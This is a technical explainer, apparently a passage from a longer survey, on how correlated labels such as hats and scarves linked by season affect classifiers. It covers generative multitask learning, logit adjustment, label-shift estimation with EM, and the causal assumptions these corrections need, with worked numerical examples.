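Current image models do worse when an object appears with other objects it rarely occurs with. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs of objects occur together in a large photo collection, then compared models' scores on images showing an object in typical and atypical pairings. Across five families of models, scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower for atypical pairings. More pretraining data did not narrow the gap, and larger models narrowed it but did not close it.

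Pasting unusual combinations of objects into the training images shrank the gap by up to 1.6 points on real photographs and 23 points on artificial ones, so the label combinations in the training data are at least part of the cause. But even an ideal classifier would do better on typical combinations, so the gap does not measure excess reliance. The shared cause may also be visible, as when a toaster and a microwave appear in a recognisable kitchen, and then it is not a target-causing confounder.

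A model may not use a correlation that exists in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for patterns correlated with the label in a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it or does neither. The word "never", for example, is more common in contradictions. They had a language model edit out each pattern while preserving the relationship between the sentences, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. The language model BERT depended on nine of ten candidate patterns. A related model, RoBERTa, depended on six and was unaffected by the patterns linked to contradiction. In film reviews, they found correlations with the sentiment label but no sign that the classifiers used them.

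### Multitask training is not required

The link is also a problem for networks that predict only one label. Hu and colleagues present it as a particular problem for multitask learning, arguing that a network that predicts both labels has to represent both parts of the input, whereas a network that predicts only one can discard the other part. Their proposition does not support this contrast, because it concerns the probability of y given f and f′, which is the target for any model that sees the whole input. A network trained only on hat labels minimises the same loss on the same photographs, and it reaches the minimum only if it also uses the scarf. The two-cue calculation above did not use scarf labels in training either.

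The contrast would hold if the single-task network received only the region around the head. In the paper's own experiments, single-task networks also used the other task's part of the input, though less than multitask networks did. A plausible reason is that training on scarf labels builds features for recognising scarves, which the network can then use to predict hats with little extra learning.

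### A generative classifier of one label also absorbs the link

A generative classifier that models only the main label also captures the link. It learns p(x | y) rather than p(y | x), but p(x | y) still depends on p(y′ | y), the share of hat wearers who also wear a scarf, as the previous section showed. In the season collection, the classifier would learn that both cues appear together in 38.6 percent of photographs with a hat and 14.2 percent of those without. By Bayes' rule, a photograph with both cues then has a 73 percent chance of showing a hat, as in the table above. Its accuracy would again fall from 64.4 percent to 50 and 35.6 percent in the other two collections.

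The change is in p(x | y). Half the people wear hats in all three collections, so p(y) needs no correction. New label frequencies would therefore not help here, although they did with the sevens and ones.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that generative classifiers did well on several benchmarks and gives a different reason to expect an advantage. A discriminative classifier can stop learning once a shortcut explains most of the labels, while a generative one has to keep modelling the whole input. That could reduce the excess reliance on the shortcut that comes from training, but it doesn't remove the reliance already in p(y | x).

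Their own artificial data illustrate the limit. A core feature equals the label plus noise, and a spurious feature agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. They compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method that fits a bell curve to each class. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight, even with 16 training examples. When the standard deviation was 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression, both on data like the training set and on examples where the spurious feature disagrees with the label.

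Bayes' rule explains much of the change. With unlimited data, the ideal influence of the spurious feature is about 2.5 percent of the core feature's at the lower noise level and 40 percent at the higher one. LDA's formula gives 5 and 80 percent, roughly double, because it fits a bell curve to a feature that takes only two values. A generative classifier can therefore also rely too heavily on the spurious feature if it models the input poorly.

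## What changes when the labels are modelled jointly

A generative classifier of the hat label y alone learns the link with scarves because p(x | y) averages over people with and without scarves. Modelling the scarf label y′ as well avoids that average. In the factorisation p(x, y, y′) = p(x | y, y′) p(y, y′), the season affects only the joint label frequencies p(y, y′). The decisions of a classifier that compares label combinations by p(x | y, y′) alone therefore do not depend on how many training photographs were taken in winter.

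### From label probabilities to likelihoods

Estimating p(x | y, y′) directly would require a model of the whole photograph, which is difficult to build. Makino and colleagues avoid this by using Bayes' rule:

p(x | y, y′) = p(y, y′ | x) p(x) / p(y, y′)

For a given photograph, p(x) is the same for all four combinations of hat and scarf, so it does not affect which one scores highest. The ranking therefore depends only on p(y, y′ | x) divided by the joint label frequency. A joint discriminative classifier estimates p(y, y′ | x), and one can count the label frequencies in the training set.

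Sun and colleagues take the same step, which they call the "scaled likelihood trick" and credit to *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (Renals, Morgan and colleagues, 1994). Speech recognisers of the time needed the probability of a sound given a speech unit, but neural networks provided the probability of the unit given the sound. Dividing the network's output by the unit's frequency gave the needed probability, up to a constant factor.

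The next table applies the trick to a photograph that shows the scarf cue but not the hat cue. The scarf cue is again right 90 percent of the time and the hat cue 60 percent. The last column gives the true likelihood, which for someone wearing both garments is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

| Combination | p(y, y′ \| x) | p(y, y′) | Ratio | p(x \| y, y′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat and scarf | 0.52 | 0.34 | 1.53 | 0.36 |
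| Hat only | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Scarf only | 0.37 | 0.16 | 2.29 | 0.54 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Each ratio is about 4.2 times the likelihood, so the two columns rank the combinations in the same order. A hat and a scarf is the most probable combination before the division, but a scarf without a hat ranks first afterwards, which fits a photograph with no hat cue.

Training on label combinations does not by itself change the predicted probability of a hat. The probabilities of the two combinations that include a hat add up to 55 percent, the same as a classifier trained only on hats would give. A generative classifier that combined the true joint likelihood with the training frequencies would also give 55 percent. The answer changes only when someone replaces the training frequencies, which joint modelling makes possible. An ideal joint discriminative classifier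 and an ideal generative one therefore give the same corrected answer. If one does better in practice, it must be because it estimates its probabilities better from limited data.

### The best pair and the best label

Makino and colleagues select the pair of labels with the highest score and take y from that pair. This is the best choice if both labels have to be right. If only the hat matters, it is better to add up the scores for the two values of y′:

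argmax over y of Σ p(y, y′ | x) q(y, y′) / p(y, y′), summed over the values of y′

Here q(y, y′) is the joint label frequency expected in use. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* that when these frequencies are equal, this rule maximises group-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label combination. Sun and colleagues also sum over the auxiliary label.

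The two rules can disagree. Suppose a blurred patch of wool appears in 3 percent of photographs of people with both garments, 3 percent of those with only a hat, 4 percent of those with only a scarf and none of those with neither. If all four combinations are equally common, the most probable combination given the patch is a scarf without a hat. But the probability of a hat is 6/10, so "hat" is the better answer. The rules agree when the photograph leaves no doubt about the scarf, because only one term in the sum then matters. Liu and colleagues rely on this simplification in their training method, which assumes that each image clearly has one value of the auxiliary label.

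### The GMTL rule

Generative multitask learning (GMTL) uses an approximation that works with ordinary multitask networks, which estimate each label separately:

argmax over y and y′ of log p(y | x) + log p(y′ | x) − α log p(y, y′), with α between 0 and 1

The first two terms replace log p(y, y′ | x), and α controls how strongly the rule discounts the joint label frequencies. To see what α means, suppose that the frequencies in use are q(y, y′). The best pair is then the one that maximises

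log p(y, y′ | x) − log p(y, y′) + log q(y, y′)

If q(y, y′) is proportional to p(y, y′)^(1−α), the last two terms equal −α log p(y, y′) plus a constant. Choosing α therefore means assuming how often each combination of labels occurs. With α = 0, the assumed frequencies are those in the training data, and the rule makes the usual multitask prediction. With α = 1, all combinations are equally common. With α = 0.5, the season frequencies of 0.34 and 0.16 become about 0.30 and 0.20.

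Makino and colleagues stress that one cannot tune α in the usual way, because the training data contain no information about the label frequencies when the classifier is used. They suggest raising α until accuracy on held-out training data has dropped as far as one will accept. This limits the loss of accuracy if the frequencies do not change, but it does not show whether the chosen α suits the new data. If the new frequencies are known, one can put q(y, y′) directly into the rule and omit α.

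The estimate of p(y, y′) is the number of times each pair occurs divided by the total. A pair that never occurs would have frequency zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Makino and colleagues add a small pseudocount to every pair. Its size can greatly affect the score. With 1,000 photographs and a pseudocount of 1, an unseen pair gets a frequency of about 1 in 1,000, and at α = 1 the rule multiplies its score by about 1,000. With a pseudocount of 0.01, it multiplies the score by about 100,000.

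Makino and colleagues consider such sparse counts the main obstacle to using GMTL with more labels. One of their datasets has 100 kinds of object and 64 kinds of scene, which makes 6,400 combinations. Missing labels make the counts even sparser, because an example is counted only if all its labels are present.

### Where the approximation overcorrects

Makino and colleagues say they use the product p(y | x) p(y′ | x) only for convenience, since it contradicts their own causal graph. They argue that the product is acceptable as long as p(y, y′) captures the dependence between the labels, and the season example shows when this works.

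If the photograph definitely shows a scarf, the approximation is exact. In the training collection, knowing that a scarf is present multiplies the odds of a hat by 0.68/0.32, or 2.125. At α = 1, dividing by the joint frequencies multiplies the hat's score relative to "no hat" by 0.16/0.34, which cancels that factor exactly.

Because the scarf cue is uncertain, it multiplies the odds of a hat by only 1.81. The odds are still divided by the full 2.125, which leaves a factor of 0.85 when the cue is present and 1.17 when it is absent. The cue is now evidence against a hat, although it should have no effect under equal frequencies.

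Whether this changes the decision depends on how clearly the photograph shows the hat. The table gives the score of the best pair with a hat divided by the score of the best pair without one. The rule predicts a hat when this ratio is above 1. The right-hand columns use a weaker hat cue, which appears in 52 percent of photographs with a hat and 48 percent of those without.

| Cues in the photograph | Exact, 60% hat cue | GMTL, 60% hat cue | Exact, 52% hat cue | GMTL, 52% hat cue |
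|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.50 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Hat cue only | 1.50 | 1.76 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Scarf cue only | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Neither | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.08 |

With the 60 percent cue, GMTL makes the same decisions as the exact rule. With the 52 percent cue, it predicts a hat exactly when the scarf cue is absent. This labels 35.6 percent of the training collection correctly, compared with 52 percent for the exact rule.

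In the shop example, where people get either a free hat or a free scarf, the same mistake gives 64.4 percent accuracy, while the exact rule still gives 52 percent. A method that overcorrects can therefore score higher than the exact rule in an experiment that reverses the link between the labels.

Most of the error in this example comes from selecting the best pair, which treats the more likely scarf label as certain. If we instead sum the GMTL scores over y′, the leftover factor with the 60 percent hat cue is between 0.98 and 1.02, and accuracy with the weaker cue returns to 52 percent. Lowering α to 0.79 also removes the error here. The best α can therefore be below 1 even when equal frequencies are the right assumption, so it is an imperfect measure of how much the frequencies have changed.

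A joint discriminative classifier avoids the approximation. Makino and colleagues used one, a four-class network, in some of their experiments to check whether the product was a good enough approximation.

### Which label frequencies to assume

The next table shows the probability of a hat for the photograph with a scarf cue but no hat cue, under different assumptions about the frequencies. Every calculation uses the exact joint likelihood.

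| Assumed frequencies | Both; neither | Hat only; scarf only | Probability of a hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.34 each | 0.16 each | 55% |
| Tempered, α = 0.5 | 0.30 each | 0.20 each | 47% |
| Uniform | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 40% |
| Reversed, as in the shop example | 0.16 each | 0.34 each | 27% |

No α between 0 and 1 produces the reversed frequencies, which would require α = 2. Sun and colleagues contrast this kind of restriction with their own method, which can estimate any set of frequencies.

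Another option is to assume that each label is as common as in training but that the two are independent. In the original collection this is the same as assuming uniform frequencies, because half the people wear a hat and half wear a scarf. In the collection with 80 percent winter photographs, 68 percent of people wear a hat and 68 percent wear a scarf. The same photograph has a 67 percent chance of showing a hat under the training frequencies, 59 percent if the labels are independent and 40 percent if all combinations are equally common. The uniform assumption removes the link between the labels but also discards the information that hats are common.

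### Changing the frequencies during training

One can also change the frequencies during training. Makar and colleagues make the labels independent by weighting each example by p(y) p(y′) / p(y, y′), but this reweighting has high variance when some combinations are rare. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 people in a collection wore one garment without the other, split evenly between hats and scarves. Each of those 10 photographs would get a weight of 50, and the weighted collection would have an effective sample size of only about 40 by the usual formula.

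Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the network's internal features toward the same distribution for both values of the auxiliary label. A simpler alternative is to subsample, keeping the same number of examples for each combination of labels. Subsampling would leave 640 of the 1,000 photographs in the original collection, but only 20 in the extreme one.

Weighting the training examples can also have little effect on a flexible network. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, explain that a model that fits every training example with zero loss remains optimal however the examples are weighted. They studied single-label classification with very unequal class frequencies and recommended adjusting the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. One version subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency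 from its logit after training. The other adds that logarithm to the logit in the training loss and leaves it out when making predictions. The two are equivalent for simple models with a convex loss, but they may give a neural network different parameters.

Sun and colleagues apply the training version to label pairs. For a photograph of someone with a scarf but no hat, the training loss adds log 0.16 to the logit for "scarf only" and log 0.34 to the logit for "hat and scarf". The correct class then comes out ahead only if its original logit exceeds the other by more than log(0.34/0.16), or about 0.75. The network therefore needs stronger evidence for rare combinations than it would in ordinary training.

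Liu and colleagues use a similar loss when nobody has recorded the auxiliary label. They train one network to rely more heavily than usual on the easy cue and use its predictions to guess the missing label. They then train a second network with adjusted logits. The method depends on the first network's predictions following the auxiliary label closely enough to replace it.

Menon and colleagues also multiply the adjustment by a tunable number, τ, which has the same role in the formula as α in GMTL. They use it because neural networks often give probabilities that are too high or too low. Setting τ to a value other than 1 has the same effect on the decision as rescaling the logits and then making the full adjustment. An α that works well in GMTL may therefore be correcting for the network's over- or underconfidence as well as for the label frequencies.

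The network's average prediction can also differ from the frequencies in its training data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) recommends dividing by that average instead of by those frequencies. In twelve comparisons on two image datasets with many rare classes, this raised the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Those tests used single labels, but the same mismatch could arise with pairs of labels.

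### Estimating the frequencies from unlabelled inputs

Sun and colleagues estimate the new frequencies from the photographs on which the classifier will be used. Their method, Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation (TTLSA), requires both labels in training but only unlabelled inputs afterwards. It treats each pair of labels m = (y, y′) as a single class and relies on expectation–maximisation (EM), which Saerens and colleagues had used for single labels in 2002. Let π(m) be the current estimate of how common m is. It starts at the training frequency, and the algorithm then repeats two steps:

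1. For every new input x, calculate the probability of each label pair under the current estimate. This is proportional to π(m) p(m | x) / p(m), where p(m | x) and p(m) come from training.
2. Average these probabilities over all the new inputs. The averages become the next π(m).

Suppose the new photographs come from the shop example and the hat cue is as reliable as the scarf cue, appearing in 90 percent of photographs with a hat and 10 percent of those without. The two cues are both present or both absent in 38 percent of the new photographs, compared with 62 percent in training. With many photographs, the estimated share of people wearing both garments or neither falls from 68 percent to 54, 45 and 40 percent in the first three rounds, then approaches the true figure of 32 percent.

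With the original 60 percent hat cue, the corresponding figures for the cues are 47 percent in the shop example and 53 percent in training. The first round lowers the estimate only to 67 percent. With unlimited photographs, enough rounds would still bring it down to 32 percent. But in a sample of 64, one of the sizes that Sun and colleagues tested, chance alone typically shifts the observed share by about 6 points, as much as the change that the method has to detect.

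If the hat cue carried no information, even unlimited photographs would not reveal how hats and scarves go together. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) states a similar condition for a related problem in which the auxiliary label is also known when the classifier is used. It requires that, within enough of the groups, the rest of the input is informative about the main label. The paper's method fits a classifier to the training data and then estimates the shift by comparing training inputs with new ones. For hats and scarves, this would give one correction to the log-odds of a hat for people with scarves and another for people without.

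EM also needs calibrated probabilities. When the classifier gives a probability of 70 percent, it should be correct about 70 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues rescale the logits and add a separate offset for each label pair, using labelled validation data from the training distribution. In their chest X-ray experiment, leaving out this calibration seemed to harm the estimated frequencies most. When there are many label pairs, they can also add pseudocounts to the averages in EM's second step to keep the estimates from becoming too extreme.

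*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) proposes an alternative to EM for estimating label frequencies. It was consistently more accurate than EM on two standard image datasets, with both well and poorly calibrated classifiers. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends EM to labels that need not come from a finite set of classes. Since TTLSA treats a pair of labels as one class, it could in principle use any estimator designed for single labels.

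### Remove the link or adapt to it?

Uniform or independent frequencies remove the link between the labels, whereas TTLSA adapts to whatever link exists in the new data. Researchers disagree about which aim is better.

Sun and colleagues argue for adaptation by comparing the link to a doctor's knowledge of how common a disease is. Even after a positive result on a good test, a patient may still be unlikely to have the disease if it is rare among people with their background. If an X-ray shows something about that background, this information can help the classifier interpret an ambiguous image, provided it uses frequencies from the current patient population.

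In the season example, with the 60 percent hat cue, a classifier that ignores the scarf is 60 percent accurate in each collection. Using the correct frequencies raises accuracy to 64.4 percent in the training collection and the shop example and leaves it at 60 percent in the mild season. Using the correct frequencies is therefore never less accurate here than ignoring the scarf, and the two are equally accurate when the labels are independent.

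The loss from adapting wrongly is much larger. In the shop example, a classifier that used the training frequencies would be right only 35.6 percent of the time. Suppose the new collection must be one of these two and the classifier has to commit to one set of frequencies. Using the link then beats ignoring it only if the classifier has more than about an 85 percent chance of choosing the right set. This favours removing the link when there are few or no new photographs from which to estimate the frequencies.

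*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) also favours adaptation but objects that TTLSA needs labels for the unstable feature, which are rarely available. Its method uses a stable feature to give the new inputs provisional labels, then learns from these how to use the unstable one. In the shop example, one could label a photograph "hat" whenever the hat cue is present. The scarf cue appears in 47 percent of the photographs with this provisional label and 53 percent of the others. Since the hat cue is right only 60 percent of the time, this gap of about 6 points is only a fifth of the real one. Correcting for this shows, without any scarf labels, that the scarf cue appears in 35.6 percent of photographs with a hat and 64.4 percent of those without.

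The proof requires the two features to be independent given the label within each environment, as the cues are here. The relationship between the stable feature and the label must also stay the same across environments. This second condition would fail in the all-winter collection, where the hat cue is a stronger sign of a hat because hats are more common.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, reject any fixed choice between the two. They consider a different causal graph, in which some causes of the outcome are unobserved and another variable acts as a proxy for them. In their example, the outcome is the sum of an observed cause, an unobserved cause and noise. The proxy is the unobserved cause minus the observed one, plus separate noise. If the two causes and the two noise terms are independent and each has a variance of 1, adding the proxy to a model fitted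 on undisturbed data reduces the expected squared error from 2 to 1.5. If something later adds noise with a variance above 2 to the proxy, the model that uses the proxy does worse than the one that omits it.

Their method learns from several training environments to recognise such changes in unlabelled data, for example from the proxy's variance, and drops the proxy when it seems unreliable. It did better than a fixed choice about whether to use the proxy in simulations and two applications, though only slightly in the census income application. Zuo and Wang also prove that the method can't work if two kinds of shift look the same in the unlabelled data but call for different choices.

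Removal comes with a guarantee that requires no new data. Makar and colleagues prove that the best classifier for independent labels has the same expected loss however the link between the labels changes. They assume that the main label stays equally common, that it affects the input only through features the other label does not influence, and that these features can be recovered from the input.

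The blurred photographs from earlier violate the last assumption, because they show only whether there is wool around the head or neck. When the labels are independent, the best rule is to predict a hat whenever there is wool, which is wrong only for people who wear a scarf without a hat. This rule is 75 percent accurate in the mild season, 84 percent in the training collection and 66 percent in the shop example. Accuracy therefore still varies after the link between the labels is removed from the training data, when the input mixes the effects of the two labels.

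TTLSA combines removal and adaptation. It starts with logit adjustment because a network trained on strongly linked labels may rely on the easy cue and fail to learn the features it would need on other data. It then restores the training frequencies, calibrates the probabilities and adapts them to the new data. Sun and colleagues use logit adjustment alone for accuracy on the label combination where the network does worst, and add EM for average accuracy on the new data.

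Sun and colleagues acknowledge that when the auxiliary label is a person's sex or race, rules on equal treatment may discourage or forbid using it, even where it improves predictions. They also warn that if a new site records labels differently, for instance with more errors for one group of patients, the adapted model may reproduce the resulting bias.

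## When the causal assumptions fail

The corrections in the previous section all require p(x | y, y′) to stay the same when the label frequencies change. Sun and colleagues call this requirement a "central weakness" of their method. In the season graph, the requirement follows from the arrows, so it may fail if an arrow is missing or points the wrong way.

### Winter light through a window

Suppose the room has a window, and pale winter light falls on the person. The season now affects the photograph directly, which adds the arrow u → x and a new backdoor path, y ← u → x. Neither garment blocks this path, so it stays open even if we condition on both labels. The distribution for given clothes in a given season, p(x | y, y′, u), is still fixed, but without the season we have only its average:

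p(x | y, y′) = Σ p(x | y, y′, u) p(u | y, y′), summed over the values of u

The weights p(u | y, y′) depend on how common each season is, so p(x | y, y′) changes when the mix of seasons changes.

Suppose pale light appears in 90 percent of winter photographs and 10 percent of summer ones, whatever people wear. In the original collection of 1,000 photographs, 320 of the 340 people with both garments appear in winter photographs, so 85 percent of the 340 photographs have pale light. The figure is 50 percent for people with one garment and 15 percent for people with neither. In an all-winter collection, it would be 90 percent for all three groups.

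Correcting the label frequencies removes only part of the resulting link between pale light and hats. Without a correction, a photograph with pale light has a 74 percent chance of showing a hat. Assuming that all four label combinations are equally common lowers the chance to 68 percent, even though light and hats are unrelated within a season.

If the photographs have dates, one can treat the season as a further label and correct for all three. One can also vary the light artificially. Ilse and colleagues randomly change features such as brightness and hue in the training images to simulate an intervention on them. To choose a change, they train a classifier to recognise the environment and pick the change that makes this hardest. They warn that one usually cannot check whether the changes cover everything the environment affects, and that the changes may also damage features of the main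 label. The second problem is a real risk here because hats and scarves also help to identify the season.

A frequency correction still gives the right answer after some changes in p(x | y, y′). *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows p(x | y) to change by a factor h(x) that is the same for every label. Such a factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The factor would be the same for every label if, for example, potted plants became more common in the background regardless of what people wore. The winter light does not meet this condition, because moving from the original collection to the all-winter one makes pale light about six times as common among people with neither garment but only 1.06 times as common among people with both.

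*Mitigating Input-Causing Confounding in Multimodal Learning via the Backdoor Adjustment* (Makino, Geras and Cho, 2022) studies a different graph, in which a hidden variable causes several inputs and the inputs cause the label. For example, the label might be the treatment a doctor chooses after reading a scan and a written report, both of which depend on the hospital. The hospital affects the treatment only through the scan and the report, so conditioning on both makes the treatment independent of the hospital. A classifier that is given both can therefore learn a stable p(y | x). If it is given only the scan, a path from the scan to the treatment stays open through the hospital and the report. In the season graph, one has to condition on all the labels instead.

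In practice, networks with several inputs often do worse than networks with one. Makino and colleagues attribute this to finite datasets in which the hidden variable and the label still appear dependent given all the inputs. They fit a model of the hidden variable to test for this dependence and remove it. Their experiments on artificial data support the method.

### A garment that nobody recorded

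Suppose the window is gone, but people also wear gloves, which are visible in the photographs but missing from the labels. The season influences gloves as it does hats and scarves, so the path y ← u → gloves → x stays open after conditioning on the hat and scarf labels. As a result, p(x | y, y′) depends on the mix of seasons, just as p(x | y) did when scarves were left out.

If 80 percent of people wear gloves in winter and 20 percent in summer, and a glove cue is as reliable as the scarf cue, the glove cue appears in 64.4 percent of the photographs with a hat. Giving the four combinations of hat and scarf equal weight lowers this share to 60.6 percent. The share would be 50 percent if there were no link between hats and gloves.

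Sun and colleagues reply that their assumption becomes more plausible as people record more of the factors that vary. The effect depends on which factors they record. If annotators also recorded boots, which follow the same seasonal pattern, the figure would fall only to 59.4 percent. If they recorded gloves, it would fall to 50 percent.

Every extra label also splits the photographs into smaller groups. With 1,000 photographs, the smallest group would contain 160 if two such garments were labelled, 80 for three and about 26 for four. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method and data collection become harder as the number of factors grows. But not every photograph needs every label. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a model on a small fully labelled subset and used it to fill in missing auxiliary labels. They report good worst-group accuracy with up to 90 percent of those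 labels missing.

Labelled photographs from different seasons would reveal both this problem and the one with the window, since p(x | y, y′) would differ between them. The difference alone would not show whether the cause was the light, the gloves or something else.

### When annotators judge a text

The arrows between the labels and the input can also point the other way. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) classifies language tasks by whether the input or the label came first when the data were collected. A writer's intention causes the text they write, but when other people read the text and label its intention, the text causes the label.

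When annotators pass or fail essays (x) separately for style (y) and argument (y′), the essay influences both marks (x → y and x → y′), and so does the annotator's leniency (u). Apart from the direct arrow, the only path from the essay to the style mark is x → y′ ← u → y, which the collider at y′ blocks. There is no backdoor path, so a classifier that learns p(y | x) remains correct when the mix of essays changes, provided the annotators stay the same.

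A frequency correction can do harm here. Suppose half the annotators are lenient and pass a good essay with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.5, independently for style and argument. For the strict half, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. Overall, a good essay has a 70 percent chance of passing on style and a weak one 30 percent. If 80 percent of the training essays are good but only 20 percent of the new ones are, the joint label frequencies change, which looks like target shift. Replacing the old frequencies with the new ones lowers a good essay's predicted chance of passing on style to 48 percent. The classifier would then fail good essays on style, although annotators still pass 70 percent of them.

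The argument mark is a collider, affected by both essay quality and annotator leniency, so conditioning on it makes the two correlated. Good essays are normally 40 percentage points more likely than weak ones to pass on style, but among essays that passed on argument the difference is 32 points. It is smaller because a weak essay that passed on argument probably had a lenient annotator, who is also likely to pass it on style.

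If the annotators become stricter, p(y | x) changes through the arrow u → y. The essays look the same as before, so no method that uses only unlabelled essays can detect the change. Correcting for it requires newly marked essays.

Annotators can differ considerably, at least when they are language models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score the same 977 Portuguese-language school essays on five competencies. The models' average totals differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000, or about 44 points per competency, which is slightly more than one step on the marking scale. On a separate set of English essays, the averages of two trained human raters differed by at most 1 percent of the scale, compared with 15 to 33 percent across the models.

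Marks can also be linked because one general impression of an essay influences all of them (the halo effect). The correlation between raw marks does not isolate this effect, since good writers tend to do well on every competency. Sunkavalli therefore measured the correlation that remained after accounting for essay quality and severity. Asking for each competency in a separate request roughly halved the median of this remaining correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16.

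*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that an annotator's judgements shift with their state while they work. If so, u could vary across one annotator's labels as well as between annotators.

The causal assumptions in the photograph example also need checking. A hat changes the pixels, but the hat label usually comes from someone who looked at the photograph afterwards. If annotators rarely make mistakes, the label can stand in for the hat. In blurred photographs, the label is partly a judgement, and an annotator who is quick to see clothing will tend to report both hats and scarves.

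Methods that train a network to ignore an auxiliary variable also depend on the direction of the arrows. Veitch and colleagues show that if the labels cause the text, the network's predictions should be independent of the auxiliary variable among examples with the same main label. If the text causes the main label and a hidden common cause links that label to the auxiliary variable, the predictions should be independent of the auxiliary variable across all examples. The two conditions are generally incompatible. In one experiment, a network predicted from a review whether the product was clothing, with the reviewer's sentiment as the auxiliary variable. The product influences the text, so the first condition applies. Training with a penalty for violating the second condition made the network more sensitive to swaps between positive and negative adjectives.

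### Selection, or one label causing the other

The choice of examples can also make labels correlated. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be correlated in the dataset.

What the selection depends on determines whether a frequency correction works:

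- **The labels only.** If someone chose photographs by their hat and scarf labels, p(x | y, y′) is unchanged and the correction works as before.
- **The input only.** If someone discarded dark photographs, p(x | y, y′) may change, but p(y, y′ | x) stays the same for the photographs that remain. An ideal classifier then needs no correction, and making one introduces an error.
- **Both.** If someone kept only photographs whose labels seemed to fit, as in the rebuilt ImageNet test set, both distributions can change.

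One label may also cause the other, a possibility that *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) includes in its model of how labels produce an input. Suppose the season has no effect, but a shop sells hats together with scarves, so that 68 percent of people with hats wear a scarf, compared with 32 percent of people without hats. The joint likelihood is still fixed, and the correction still works if the shop stops selling sets. But y → y′ → x is now a causal path, and removing the link between the labels only loses information as long as the shop keeps selling sets.

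If wearing a scarf causes people to wear a hat, there is a backdoor path y ← y′ → x. Conditioning on the scarf label y′ blocks this path, so correcting the joint frequencies works here too.

We cannot distinguish a common cause from either direction of causation using the label counts alone, because all three can produce the same table of 340, 160, 160 and 340 photographs. In an experiment, handing everyone a hat would leave the share of people with scarves at 50 percent if the season is the common cause, but would raise it to 68 percent if hats cause scarves.

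The frequency correction does not require this distinction, but some other methods do. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) consider a graph in which hidden features of the input cause the label, and prove that no single independence condition is right for every kind of link between the label and another attribute. In their experiment on photographs of toys, the lighting depended on the type of toy. Accuracy was 85.4 percent when they trained the network to satisfy the right condition and between 72.7 and 79.7 percent when they used the wrong ones. Choosing the right condition generally requires knowing how the data arose, although data from several environments can sometimes identify the kind of link, for example when every attribute is recorded and all those correlated with the label are linked to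 it in the same way.

### What can be checked

Unlabelled inputs reveal little about whether p(x | y, y′) has changed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) tests whether label frequencies have changed by comparing a classifier's predictions on old and new data, but the test relies on p(x | y) being fixed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) explains that a change in p(x) must come from the label frequencies if p(x | y) is fixed, while any change in the joint distribution must come from p(y | x) if p(x) is fixed. Someone who wrongly assumed that p(x | y) was fixed could mistake a change in the light for a change in clothing.

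Unlabelled data can occasionally rule out the assumption that p(x | y, y′) is unchanged. Under that assumption, the scarf cue would appear in at most 90 percent of photographs, even if everyone wore a scarf. Finding it in 95 percent of a large new collection would therefore show that p(x | y, y′) has changed, but finding it in 60 percent might only mean that scarves are more common.

A stronger check is to take labelled photographs from several sites and, within each label combination, train a classifier to predict which site a photograph came from. If the classifier does better than chance on held-out photographs, p(x | y, y′) differs between the sites, though the difference may still be harmless, as with the potted plants. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) gives a medical example in which the assumption holds approximately. The probability of disease at a given age differs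 between two datasets, but the distribution of symptom intensity among people of the same age and disease status is about the same in both.

When a combination is rare, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. With 26 photographs, the observed frequency of a cue that appears half the time typically varies by about 10 percentage points by chance. Small datasets can also contain links that are absent from the process that produced them. In *Detecting Incidental Correlation in Multimodal Learning via Latent Variable Modeling*, Makino, Wang and colleagues (2023) measure such links between inputs and label by fitting a model with a hidden variable. They found these links in small samples of artificial data and of two datasets that combine images and text. Their measure can help people decide whether to collect more data.

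For labels that come from annotators, the most direct check is to have several annotators label the same inputs. Repeating this over time can reveal a change in standards. When Sunkavalli compared successive versions of language models, rescoring 20 fixed essays could detect four of five changes in severity with at least 86 percent probability. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

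None of these checks fully replaces a record of how the labels were made. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) recommends that people who collect text data either use examples with a single causal direction or mark the direction for each example. For a pair of translated sentences, marking the direction means noting which one is the original.

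## Experiments on artificial data with a known label correlation

Researchers who generate their own data can change only how often two labels occur together and observe how a classifier responds. They also know which part of the input belongs to which label. In the season example, they would know that the pixels around the neck depend only on the scarf, so any influence of those pixels on the hat prediction would have to come from the link between the labels or from chance patterns in the training set.

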